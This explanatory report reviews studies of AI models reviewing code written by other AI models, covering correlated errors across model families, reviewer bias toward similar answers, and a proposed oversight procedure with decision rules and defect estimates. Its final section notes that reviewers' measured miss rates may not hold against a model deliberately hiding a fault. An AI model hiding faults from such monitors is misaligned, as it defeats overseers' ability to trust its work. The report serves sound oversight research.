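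Even when errors are less correlated across families, the practical benefit can be small. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested 15 open models on judging whether claims were true, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

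For example, suppose two reviewers from one family each miss 30% of defects and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 16.6% of defects get past both, which is the 9% expected from independent reviewers plus 7.6% from the correlation (0.36 × 0.3 × 0.7). Replacing one of them with an equally good reviewer from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers the joint miss rate to 14.5%. But if the new reviewer misses 36% of defects instead of 30%, the joint miss rate is 16.5%, and almost all of the benefit is lost.

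### Whether model families are converging

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to account for accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5.

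Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to account for which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models were more similar to each other, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The study compares weaker with stronger models and doesn't follow each developer's models over time.

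Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At those rates, when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. With three Gemini models added, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models.

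Some of this correlation between models' errors may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. When a label is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong, so they appear to share an error, as in the programming exercises that Farrag checked.

Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. Adding five of them to the six leading models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, while a vote among just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best. So a weak reviewer may make different mistakes from a strong one without improving the panel.

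Shared errors also appear when models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against a list of criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that three ordinary models from different companies repeated the most confident errors of two classifier-like models more than 85% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors were independent. More powerful models from the same three companies repeated the errors too. Some of these errors may reflect unstated conventions among the human graders.

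The evidence that families are growing more alike over time is weaker. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested 105 models and found that newer releases from six developers tended to give more predictable one-word answers when asked to name things such as a language or a dance. The trend was no longer statistically significant once the researchers compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships.

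### Whether models accept answers like their own

A reviewer that would have made the author's mistake may approve it. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's. The grading model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had chosen the same answer itself, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from the same developer. Similarly, a reviewer that misreads the postage rule as "more than €50" will approve code containing that mistake.

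Goel and colleagues found that the effect extends beyond a model's own family. Each of nine judging models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51% of the time.

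The broadest comparison of model pairs is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They had 37 open models solve logic, mathematics and factual problems, then judge solutions as correct or incorrect. They defined the gain from checking as:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from models in other families. Among pairs of models from different families, the gain was smaller when their solutions were more similar.

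Lu and colleagues also report that stronger models gained less from checking their own answers but helped more when checking other families' answers. Some of the benefit to other families probably comes from the checker's strength rather than from its belonging to a different family, because a strong model usually checks weaker models, whose answers contain more errors to reject. The strongest families also checked their own work while solving problems. Qwen3 models did this in 96% of their answers and older Qwen2.5 models in 1% to 2%, which may explain why a separate self-check added little for the newer models.

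### Pairs of reviews on the same planted errors

Two models will usually report different defects in the same change, but so will two reviews by one model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a trial in which models from two families reviewed the same commit and each found problems the other missed. The trial didn't repeat the review with the same family, so it couldn't show how much of the difference was due to chance. One reviewer could also run code and used nearly twice as many tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

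Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* adds outside reviewers to the experiment with 150 errors planted in Claude Opus 4.6's documents, which were ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed all 30 documents with and without the original request. Song ran these six conditions and the four Claude conditions three times each on every document, for a total of 900 reviews.

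The table shows the reviews in which the model saw only the document. F1 is a score that combines recall and precision.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

No outside model's F1 score differed significantly from Claude's. GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors but also reported more issues that matched none of them.

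Song then combined reviews in pairs. One GPT-5.4 session had failed, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews covers only 29 documents.

| Two reviews | Errors found, all 30 documents | Errors found, 29 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) | not given |
| GPT-5.4 twice | not given | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews. It also led two GPT-5.4 reviews by 4.1 points, but that difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3 points).

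Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. In this comparison, a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as both Claude reviews together. Using two different models may also have helped, because the mixed pair found at least as many errors as two GPT-5.4 reviews, even though Claude alone found fewer errors than GPT-5.4 alone.

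The two models still shared many misses. Both found 35 errors, Claude alone found 21, GPT-5.4 alone found 29, and neither found the other 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was 0.31. A third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only two more errors.

Song also measured *overlap*, the errors both reviews found as a share of those at least one found. It averaged 52% between two Claude reviews, 59% between two GPT-5.4 reviews, and 46% between a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review. Part of the drop occurs because two reviews that find different numbers of errors can't overlap completely.

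### Code and documents gave opposite results

On the Python programs, Claude had an F1 score of 40.7% in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same prompt and 37.2% when it also saw the original request. On the tutorials, all six conditions with an outside model (30.1% to 42.1%) scored higher than all four with Claude (17.4% to 24.5%). Song suggests that Claude may understand its own programming patterns better than an outside model does.

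Claude led on the programs because of its higher precision. GPT-5.4 with the request found more of the planted errors (40.0%, against Claude's 36.7%), but 46.9% of Claude's findings matched a planted error, compared with 35.6% of GPT-5.4's. Song counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as false, even if it identified a genuine fault. The result is weak evidence that a model should review its own code, because the programs contained only 50 errors and there was no significance test.

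Outside reviewers made one kind of false alarm that a same-model reviewer would probably avoid. By a keyword count, 136 of their 1,995 unmatched findings claimed that a tool or feature mentioned in Claude's work didn't exist. The reviewers may not have encountered those tools or features in training.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Song had no raw output for the Claude reviews and excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. A program matched findings to errors, and it could credit a reviewer just for naming the right line. Its reference descriptions were in Korean, which may also have exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4, because in the run used for the paired comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while the other conditions' reviews were mostly in Korean.

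Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on which runs Song combined, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. When Song repeated the comparison on another benchmark's published results, the mixed pair found about as many errors as two same-model reviews.

Because the errors were planted, the experiment also can't show whether Claude is particularly bad at finding the mistakes it makes naturally.

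### When the reviewer rewrites the program

Xiang and colleagues tested natural mistakes by having Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's solutions to the same 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

| Author | Reviewer | Failing solutions fixed | Working solutions broken | Solutions passing before and after |
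|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's solutions, while GPT-5.5's review made Claude's worse. Both changes were statistically significant. GPT-5.5 fixed as many of Claude's failures as Claude did, but broke 13 working solutions. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding the median of a moving window of numbers with one that used a different data structure, and the new program failed.

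The final pass rate depended mainly on which model reviewed the code. It was about 90% when Claude reviewed and about 83% to 85% when GPT-5.5 did, whichever model wrote the original. We would expect this if the reviewer partly solved the problem again instead of only looking for faults.

Xiang and colleagues point out that their design can't fully separate the effect of who reviews whom from the difference in the models' ability. Claude solved many more problems alone, so GPT-5.5's code had more to fix. They also suggest that Claude had already checked its solutions more thoroughly, since it took an average of 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5.

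### When the reviewer lists bugs

An experiment by the code review company Greptile was more favourable to cross-model review. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, collected 500 pull requests written with Claude Code and 500 written with Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed every pull request three times, and Caridad measured how many known serious bugs each reported.

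| | Code written with Claude Code | Code written with Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.7% | 62.0% |
| Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 50.5% |

The averages are 61.0% for cross-model review and 52.1% for same-model review. Caridad's text confirms that the two higher figures are for cross-model review. The order of the figures suggests the placement within each pair shown here, but that placement doesn't affect the averages.

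Greptile sells AI code review and has built a feature that sends each pull request to a different model from the one that wrote it, so it benefits commercially from this result. Caridad doesn't give confidence intervals or the number of serious bugs. If a third of the roughly 1,500 known bugs were serious, the 8.9-point gap would be about three standard errors, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

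The way Caridad collected the known bugs could have biased the comparison. He identified them from review comments, using signs such as developers' votes and later changes to the code. Greptile's reviewer usually runs on an OpenAI or Anthropic model. If Greptile had more often used one company's model to review code written by the other's, the list would over-represent bugs that cross-model review is good at finding. Caridad doesn't report which models wrote the original comments.

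The instructions also affected how well GPT-5.5 performed. At first it posted only one or two comments per review, compared with seven or eight from Opus, and reported few of the known bugs. Sometimes its reasoning identified a serious bug that the review left out. When Caridad told it to aim for seven to ten comments, its recall recovered. The initial gap between the models was therefore partly due to GPT-5.5 reporting less of what it had found.

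Self-attribution bias can't explain the gap, because the reviewers didn't see their own earlier conversations. Caridad argues instead that each model tends to miss the types of bug it often introduces. Missing or wrong behaviour made up 35.1% of the bugs in Claude's code and 24.2% of those in Codex's. GPT-5.5 found 69.0% of such bugs, while Opus found 63.3%.

In Caridad's own figures, these broad types seem to explain little of the result. If we weight each reviewer's recall for each type by how common that type was in each set, cross-model review should find only about 0.6 percentage points more bugs than same-model review, but the measured gap was 8.9 points. Unless the gap was produced by how he collected the bugs, most of it must come from differences within the types, such as which missing behaviours each model overlooks.

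### Why the two experiments disagree

A good reviewer can make cross-model review look useful even if being different has no effect. A poor one can hide a real benefit. Suppose reviewer X normally finds 70% of bugs and reviewer Y finds 50%, but each finds 10 percentage points fewer in its own code:

| | Reviewed by X | Reviewed by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by X | 60% | 50% |
| Code written by Y | 70% | 40% |

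Testing only X's code would make cross-model review look harmful, because X finds more bugs in its own code than Y does, while testing only Y's code would make cross-model review appear to add 30 points. The two cross-model figures average 60%, and the two same-model figures average 50%. The difference is the 10 points we assumed, because each average includes each model once as author and once as reviewer.

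Both Caridad and Xiang and colleagues tested all four combinations, so we can make the same comparison with their results.

| Average of two combinations | Cross-model | Same-model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bugs found (Caridad) | 61.0% | 52.1% |
| Failing solutions fixed (Xiang and colleagues) | 54.4% | 46.8% |
| Working solutions broken (Xiang and colleagues) | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Solutions passing after review (Xiang and colleagues) | 86.2% | 87.9% |

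The experiments agree more than their overall results suggest. Cross-model reviewers were better at finding bugs and at fixing failing solutions, although the second result is based on only five extra fixes. Cross-model review was slightly worse overall in Xiang and colleagues' experiment because GPT-5.5 broke so many of Claude's working solutions.

The reviewers in Caridad's experiment only listed bugs, so they couldn't break a program directly, and the experiment couldn't record that kind of harm. The experiment also didn't measure how often they reported bugs that weren't there, and an author who acts on a false report may break working code. Xiang and colleagues gave the reviewer no way to comment without submitting a program. They suggest first asking the reviewer to decide whether the code needs changing.

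The averages also don't show which model should review a particular author's code. In the invented example, X is worse at reviewing its own code than Y's, but it is still better than Y at reviewing X's code.

### An experiment that would separate skill from difference

An experiment in which two models each review their own code and the other's can't show whether a benefit comes from using another family or simply another model. Song calls for an experiment that varies the author, the reviewer and the context independently. The smallest useful version would include a strong and a weaker model from each of two families. If every model reviewed code by all four, there would be 16 combinations: four in which a model reviews its own code, four in which it reviews code by the other model in its family, and eight in which it reviews code by a model from the other family.

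All four models should write changes for the same tasks. Tests, or human experts who don't know which model wrote the code, should identify the bugs. The bugs must not come mainly from one model's earlier review comments. The experiment also needs some changes without bugs, to measure false alarms. Each review should take place in a fresh session with the same material, permissions and budget, and the reviewer should report bugs without rewriting the code.

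A simple statistical model could then separate the effects:

recall = average + author effect + reviewer effect + *d* + *f*

The author effect accounts for some models' bugs being harder to find, and the reviewer effect accounts for some models being better at finding bugs. *d* is the extra recall when the reviewer is a different model from the author, and *f* is the further recall gained when the reviewer also comes from a different family. Because recall can't exceed 100%, an analysis of real data should use the odds of finding each bug instead of adding percentages.

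If recall is near 50%, a study of a single pair of models would need about 800 bugs from each author to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point benefit. It could need fewer because both models review the same bugs, or more if many bugs come from the same few changes.

Repeating every review would also show whether adding a second model finds more bugs than running the same model twice. The researchers could count the bugs that both reviews missed, first when one model did both and then when two models did one each. To show a benefit from the second model, the mixed pair would have to miss fewer bugs than two reviews by the stronger of the two models. Song's experiment was inconclusive on that comparison.

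## How to design cross-model review for oversight

Before a team uses a pair of reviewer models, it needs to measure how many of its author model's defects both reviewers miss, but it doesn't need to know why one pair reviews better than another. The procedure below starts with this measurement and then arranges the reviews so that the second adds as much as possible to the first.

1. Test candidate reviewers on changes by the model that will write the team's code. Some of these changes should contain known defects and others none.
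2. Choose the pair of reviewers with the lowest joint miss rate.
3. Run every review in a fresh session.
4. Collect each reviewer's verdict before showing it the other's.
5. Ask the reviewers to look for different things.
6. Run tests and other checks that don't rest on a model's judgement.
7. Send the changes on which the reviewers disagree to a person.

None of the studies here tested the whole procedure. The evidence for individual steps comes partly from studies of AI reviewers and partly from experiments on how programmers should organise inspections.

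### Measuring reviewers on the author's defects

Whether a review helps can depend on which model wrote the code. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5's reviews improved its own programs but made Claude's worse. A reviewer's reputation, or the share of its comments that people find useful, can't replace a test. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to test reviewers on known defects before deploying them, and conclude that reviewers that find only a third of those defects should assist people rather than decide what to merge.

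*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The pipeline's developers inserted 65 defects into copies of its code and prepared 69 harmless changes as controls. An automatic gate stopped 18 of the defects, and a reviewing model stopped 46 of the remaining 47. When they switched off the model's review, most of the defects got through.

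The developers also compared several models as reviewers. The models caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of the 69 controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most controls, so a test without controls would have made them look better than they were. Most of the objections to the controls concerned real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so a team should read some of these objections before counting them all as errors.

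Planted defects may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes a model makes by itself. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used natural mistakes instead in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They collected 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a public benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a check of every label showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude models then reviewed each patch at three effort settings, and could write and run their own tests.

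| Share of wrong patches accepted | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The difference for Sonnet could be due to chance. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. A team should therefore test each reviewer at the effort setting it plans to use.

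The acceptance rates in the table may be too high. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may have checked something the original request didn't require. Opus was also more likely to accept wrong patches for problems whose official fix it could recall from training. Testing reviewers on a team's own private code, with clear written requirements, should reduce both effects.

The team can collect natural mistakes by giving the author model tasks, withholding some of the tests, and keeping the changes that fail the withheld tests. It can then plant severe defects of types too rare to turn up this way. The reviews cost little. Shen and colleagues paid $23.30 for 270 reviews by Opus and $1.23 for 270 by Haiku.

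Collecting enough defects is harder. If a reviewer finds 60 of 100 test defects, its true recall could plausibly be between 50% and 70%, so a test of this size can't distinguish between reviewers whose recall differs by a few points. The team also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the author model or a reviewer.

### Choosing the pair

After several reviewers have examined the same test changes, the team can count the defects that both reviewers in each pair missed. This count depends on how many defects each reviewer misses and how much those misses overlap.

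Suppose reviewer X misses 30 of 100 defects, Y misses 40 and Z misses 60. X and Y both miss 15, more than the 12 expected if their misses were independent. X and Z both miss 17, slightly fewer than the 18 expected. X and Y are the better pair because they let fewer defects through, even though the misses of X and Z are less correlated.

The candidate pairs should include two reviews by the same model, which can beat a mixed pair if that model is much stronger than the other. The team should also retest the winning pair on new defects, because the best of many pairs probably scored well partly by luck.

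A simple count gives every defect equal weight. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method can be good at finding faults that rarely matter and poor at finding those that cause most failures, so a second version of their model weights each fault by how often it makes the program fail. For oversight, a team could weight defects by the harm they would do, so that a fault that lets anyone read customers' payment details counts for far more than one that charges postage on an order of exactly €50.

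Cost also affects the choice. One review by Opus at medium effort costs about as much as 12 by Haiku at high effort, according to Shen and colleagues' figures. Pairs are easier to compare if each has the same budget.

Cross-model review may not be worth paying for if the only aim is working code. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, having GPT-5.5 write programs and Claude review them cost $0.44 per problem, while Claude alone cost $0.23 and solved slightly more problems. Oversight is still a reason to pay for a second model, because a team that wants it doesn't want to rely on the model that wrote the code to judge whether the code is right.

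### How many reviewers to use

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested different arrangements of human reviewers in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*. Over 18 months, they followed 88 inspections at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler for telephone-switching software. For each piece of code, they randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to a team and used either one team or two. When there were two teams, they varied whether the code's author repaired the defects the first team found before the second team began.

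Pairs found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Splitting four people into two pairs didn't help either. Repairing defects between the two inspections had no clear benefit, and with two-person teams it doubled the typical wait before the meeting from 10 working days to 20.

The result for teams of four is surprising because reviewers seldom found the same defects, so extra reviewers should have found new ones. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams dismissed more of the issues their members had raised, possibly including real defects. But only 13 inspections used four reviewers, and nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the researchers compared defects found per thousand lines instead of recall. They could have missed a moderate benefit from larger teams.

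Porter and Votta's *What Makes Inspections Work?* reports, from a further analysis of the same inspections, that the code's size and purpose and the identity of the reviewers explained 50% of the variation in results, while the arrangement of teams and sessions explained 3%. If the same holds for AI reviewers, choosing good reviewers will help more than building an elaborate sequence of agents.

The long wait in human code review came from having to schedule a second meeting. A model can start as soon as the author has repaired the code, so it is practical to review the code again after each repair. This is useful because repairs can break working code.

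### Keeping the reviews separate

The main reason to review in a fresh session is self-attribution bias. Whether a fresh session finds more defects is less certain, since *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports no significant difference between a fresh session and a single review in the original session.

A reviewer from another model family wrote none of the earlier replies in the conversation, but it can still read the author's reasoning if the review tool passes that on. The tool should show the reviewer the requirement and the code but leave out the author's argument that the code is correct, because that argument could mislead the reviewer, as the description of the Selenium change did.

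Reviewers should also reach their verdicts separately, because a model that has seen an earlier verdict tends to move towards it. Song describes a pilot in which the same model acted in turn as worker, verifier and director on a task. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. This is weak evidence, since Song's new paper doesn't rely on the earlier report, but it is consistent with the experiments on deference.

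Human inspectors traditionally met to pool their findings, believing that discussion would reveal more defects. Estimates of the share of defects first found in the meeting vary widely. Porter and colleagues found 30% in their own inspections. They cite an estimate of about 25% by Watts Humphrey and one of only 5% by Votta, who studied 50 inspections of software designs. Design reviewers may prepare more thoroughly, which would leave fewer defects to find in the meeting.

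Even the higher figures don't justify a meeting, because the reviewers could have spent the same time reading. Porter and Votta describe an experiment that made this comparison with 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers. After everyone searched for defects alone, some teams met, while the members of other teams searched alone again. The teams that never met found more defects in total, because the second search found more new defects than the meeting did.

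Meetings were still useful for rejecting false alarms. In the Lucent inspections, they removed about 26% of the issues that individual reviewers had raised.

Sharing specific findings early may be harmless, though the same may not be true of approvals. Lucent later tried a web tool that showed each reviewer's findings to the others almost immediately and eliminated the meeting. Early results suggested that inspections finished about 25% sooner with no apparent loss of effectiveness.

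An AI review can get the benefits of both independent review and cross-checking. The system first records each model's verdict and findings separately. Each model then receives the other's findings, without the overall verdict, and tries to confirm or refute them from the code. If a model withdraws an objection, the system should keep the original on record, because the model may be deferring to the other rather than correcting a mistake.

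### Giving reviewers different tasks

Two reviewers with the same general instruction may examine the same obvious places and neglect the rest. In an experiment by Porter and Votta, 23 teams of three people inspected documents that specified what a program should do. Some reviewers had no set method, some had a checklist, and others followed a *scenario*, a procedure for finding one class of defect. Each member of a scenario team looked for a different class.

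Reviewers who used scenarios found a larger share of the defects than those who used checklists or no method. They found more defects of the class their scenario covered and no fewer of the others. Checklists were no better than no method. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) repeated the experiment in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* and got partly different results, so the advantage of scenarios may not be reliable.

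A short instruction about what to look for may be enough to improve a review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a change that contained security flaws. Developers told to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect a flaw as those given no special instruction. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the change.

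If only Claude looks for security flaws and only GPT looks for wrong behaviour, the team loses the benefit of having a second model check for each type of defect. For the defects that worry it most, the team should have both models do the same focused review in separate sessions. At least one reviewer should also check the whole change against its requirement, so that a fault like the one in the postage rule isn't missed because neither assignment covers it.

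Smaller changes could reduce false alarms. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, gave 28 developers about 100 lines of code that combined a new feature with a reorganisation of existing code. Half received everything in one pull request, and the other half received it split into two. The code contained three planted defects, so each group of 14 could have found 42 in total.

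| Total for 14 reviewers | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found | 20 of 42 | 17 of 42 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Splitting changes may also reduce AI reviewers' false alarms, since both people and models raise them when they misunderstand code. A team can easily test this by telling the author model to submit unrelated edits separately and measuring false rejections before and after. It shouldn't expect the reviewers to find more defects.

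### Checks that don't rest on a model's judgement

Two models can share a misunderstanding, but running a test gives the same result whatever the models conclude. Testing also finds different faults than reading does, as the railway signalling experiment showed. A failed test should therefore block a change even if both reviewers approve it.

Passing tests are weaker evidence. Every wrong patch in Shen and colleagues' study had passed the benchmark's original tests, and reviewers working at high effort still accepted about half of these patches, although they were free to write more tests. A test checks the requirement only as its author understood it. If the model that wrote "more than 50" also writes the tests, one of them may check that a €50 basket incurs postage, and the faulty code will pass.

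Someone other than the author should therefore work out the tests' expected results from the requirement, preferably before seeing the code. For the shop, one test would submit a basket of exactly €50 and check that postage is zero. A second model can draft these tests, but a person should approve the expected results for the most important rules, because otherwise the tests still depend on a model's judgement.

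Running code can also expose false alarms. Farrag used the reviewers' proposed fixes to check their objections, and this filter removed 62 of 195 false rejections. A reviewer that claims to have found a bug could supply an input that triggers it. The code could then be run on that input, and a person could check whether the result breaks the requirement.

### Comparing decision rules

The team must also decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are defective. Each reviewer catches 60% of the defective changes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, and 25% of the defective changes get past both reviewers.

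At least one reviewer then catches 75% of the defective changes, or 7.5 on average, and both catch 45% (60% + 60% − 75%). If their false flags are independent, at least one reviewer flags 19% of the 90 sound changes (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and both flag 1%.

| Rule | Defective changes stopped (of 10) | Sound changes stopped (of 90) | Changes for a person to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one reviewer | 6.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
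| Block if either reviewer flags the change | 7.5 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Block only if both flag it | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Block if both flag it, and let a person settle disagreements | 6.3 | 2.5 | 19.2 |

The last row assumes the person is no better than the models, catching 60% of the disputed defects and wrongly stopping 10% of the disputed sound changes. The person may do better, since checking a specific objection is easier than finding a defect. Someone who judged every dispute correctly would stop 7.5 defective changes and only 0.9 sound ones.

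Adding a second model and blocking a change only when both reviewers object weakens oversight. It produces fewer false alarms than using one reviewer, but it also stops fewer defective changes. The rule also works badly when the reviewers have different tasks, because a model looking for security flaws is unlikely to flag an incorrect postage rule.

Blocking a change on either flag stops three more defective changes than requiring both, but also 16.2 more sound ones. It is therefore the better rule if letting a defect through does more than 5.4 times as much harm as stopping a sound change. When only one change in 100 is defective, that threshold rises to about 59 times. The rule suits code where a defect could do great harm, but it would be tiresome for a prototype.

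The false flags may not be independent, since two models can misread the same code in the same way. If the correlation between them were 0.4, blocking a change when either model flags it would stop about 14 sound changes instead of 17, and blocking only when both flag it would stop about 4 instead of 1.

If disagreements between the models go to a person, that person reviews about 19 changes in 100. The person should see the specific objection and the evidence for it before learning that the other model approved the change. The person should also judge any change that both models flag for different defects, because neither model has confirmed the other's finding.

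Under this arrangement, no person sees the 2.5 defective changes that both models approve. They are among 75.4 changes approved by both, so a person who read ten of those at random would come across a defective one less than a third of the time. Random checks are too inefficient to catch most of the defects that both models miss, but over many months they can show roughly how common those defects are. To stop the worst ones, the team can require a person to review every change to its most sensitive code, such as the code that handles payments or access rights, whatever the models decide.

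### Estimating how many defects remain

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two reviewers to estimate how many defects the code contains. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them. If half of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish.

In code review, the defects that the first reviewer found are the marked fish. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of defects found by the two reviewers, and *m* the number found by both. The share of the second reviewer's defects that the first also found, *m*/*n*₂, serves as an estimate of the first reviewer's recall. Dividing *n*₁ by this recall gives the estimated total:

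estimated total = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

In Song's experiment, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both models found. The estimated total is 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102, but Song had planted 150. Together the models found 85 errors, so the estimate would leave about 17 unfound, when 65 actually remained.

The estimate is too low because the models tended to find the same errors. Claude found 55% of the errors that GPT-5.4 found but only 37% of all the errors, so the errors in GPT-5.4's list were easier for Claude than the rest. The earlier formula for joint misses explains this. Two reviewers' finds have the same covariance as their misses, and writing *r*₁ and *r*₂ for their recalls gives:

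estimated total = true total × *r*₁*r*₂ / (*r*₁*r*₂ + covariance)

A positive covariance therefore makes the estimate too low, and the error is largest when the reviewers share many blind spots. In the example with ten defective changes, each reviewer catches six, and 4.5 of those are caught by both, which gives an estimate of eight. Together the reviewers catch 7.5, so the estimate implies that only 0.5 escaped, when 2.5 actually did.

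Porter and colleagues had the opposite problem when they tried the method at Lucent. Their inspectors often found no defects in common, so *m* was zero and the formula gave no answer. They concluded that the method didn't suit their data. False alarms can also distort the estimate, because a mistaken finding by one reviewer adds to *n*₁ or *n*₂ but seldom to *m*.

With AI reviewers, it is safer to treat the estimated number of remaining defects as a rough minimum. If it is high, the change needs more work. A low estimate is no reason to approve the change, because two models that overlook the same defects can produce a low estimate even when many remain.

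The team can also use known defects to estimate how many defects the code contains. If the chosen pair found 75% of the defects in the team's test and later finds 30 real ones, the code probably contained about 40. This calculation accounts for defects that both models tend to miss, but only if the test defects were about as hard to find as the real ones.

### The limit to accidental defects

All of these numbers come from defects that nobody was trying to hide. Shen and colleagues say that their wrong patches were ordinary mistakes, and the same is true of nearly all the other defects in the experiments behind this procedure. The miss rates that a team measures on such defects may not hold for a model that deliberately hides a fault. The team can therefore use them to estimate how well cross-model review guards against an unreliable author, but not a dishonest one.
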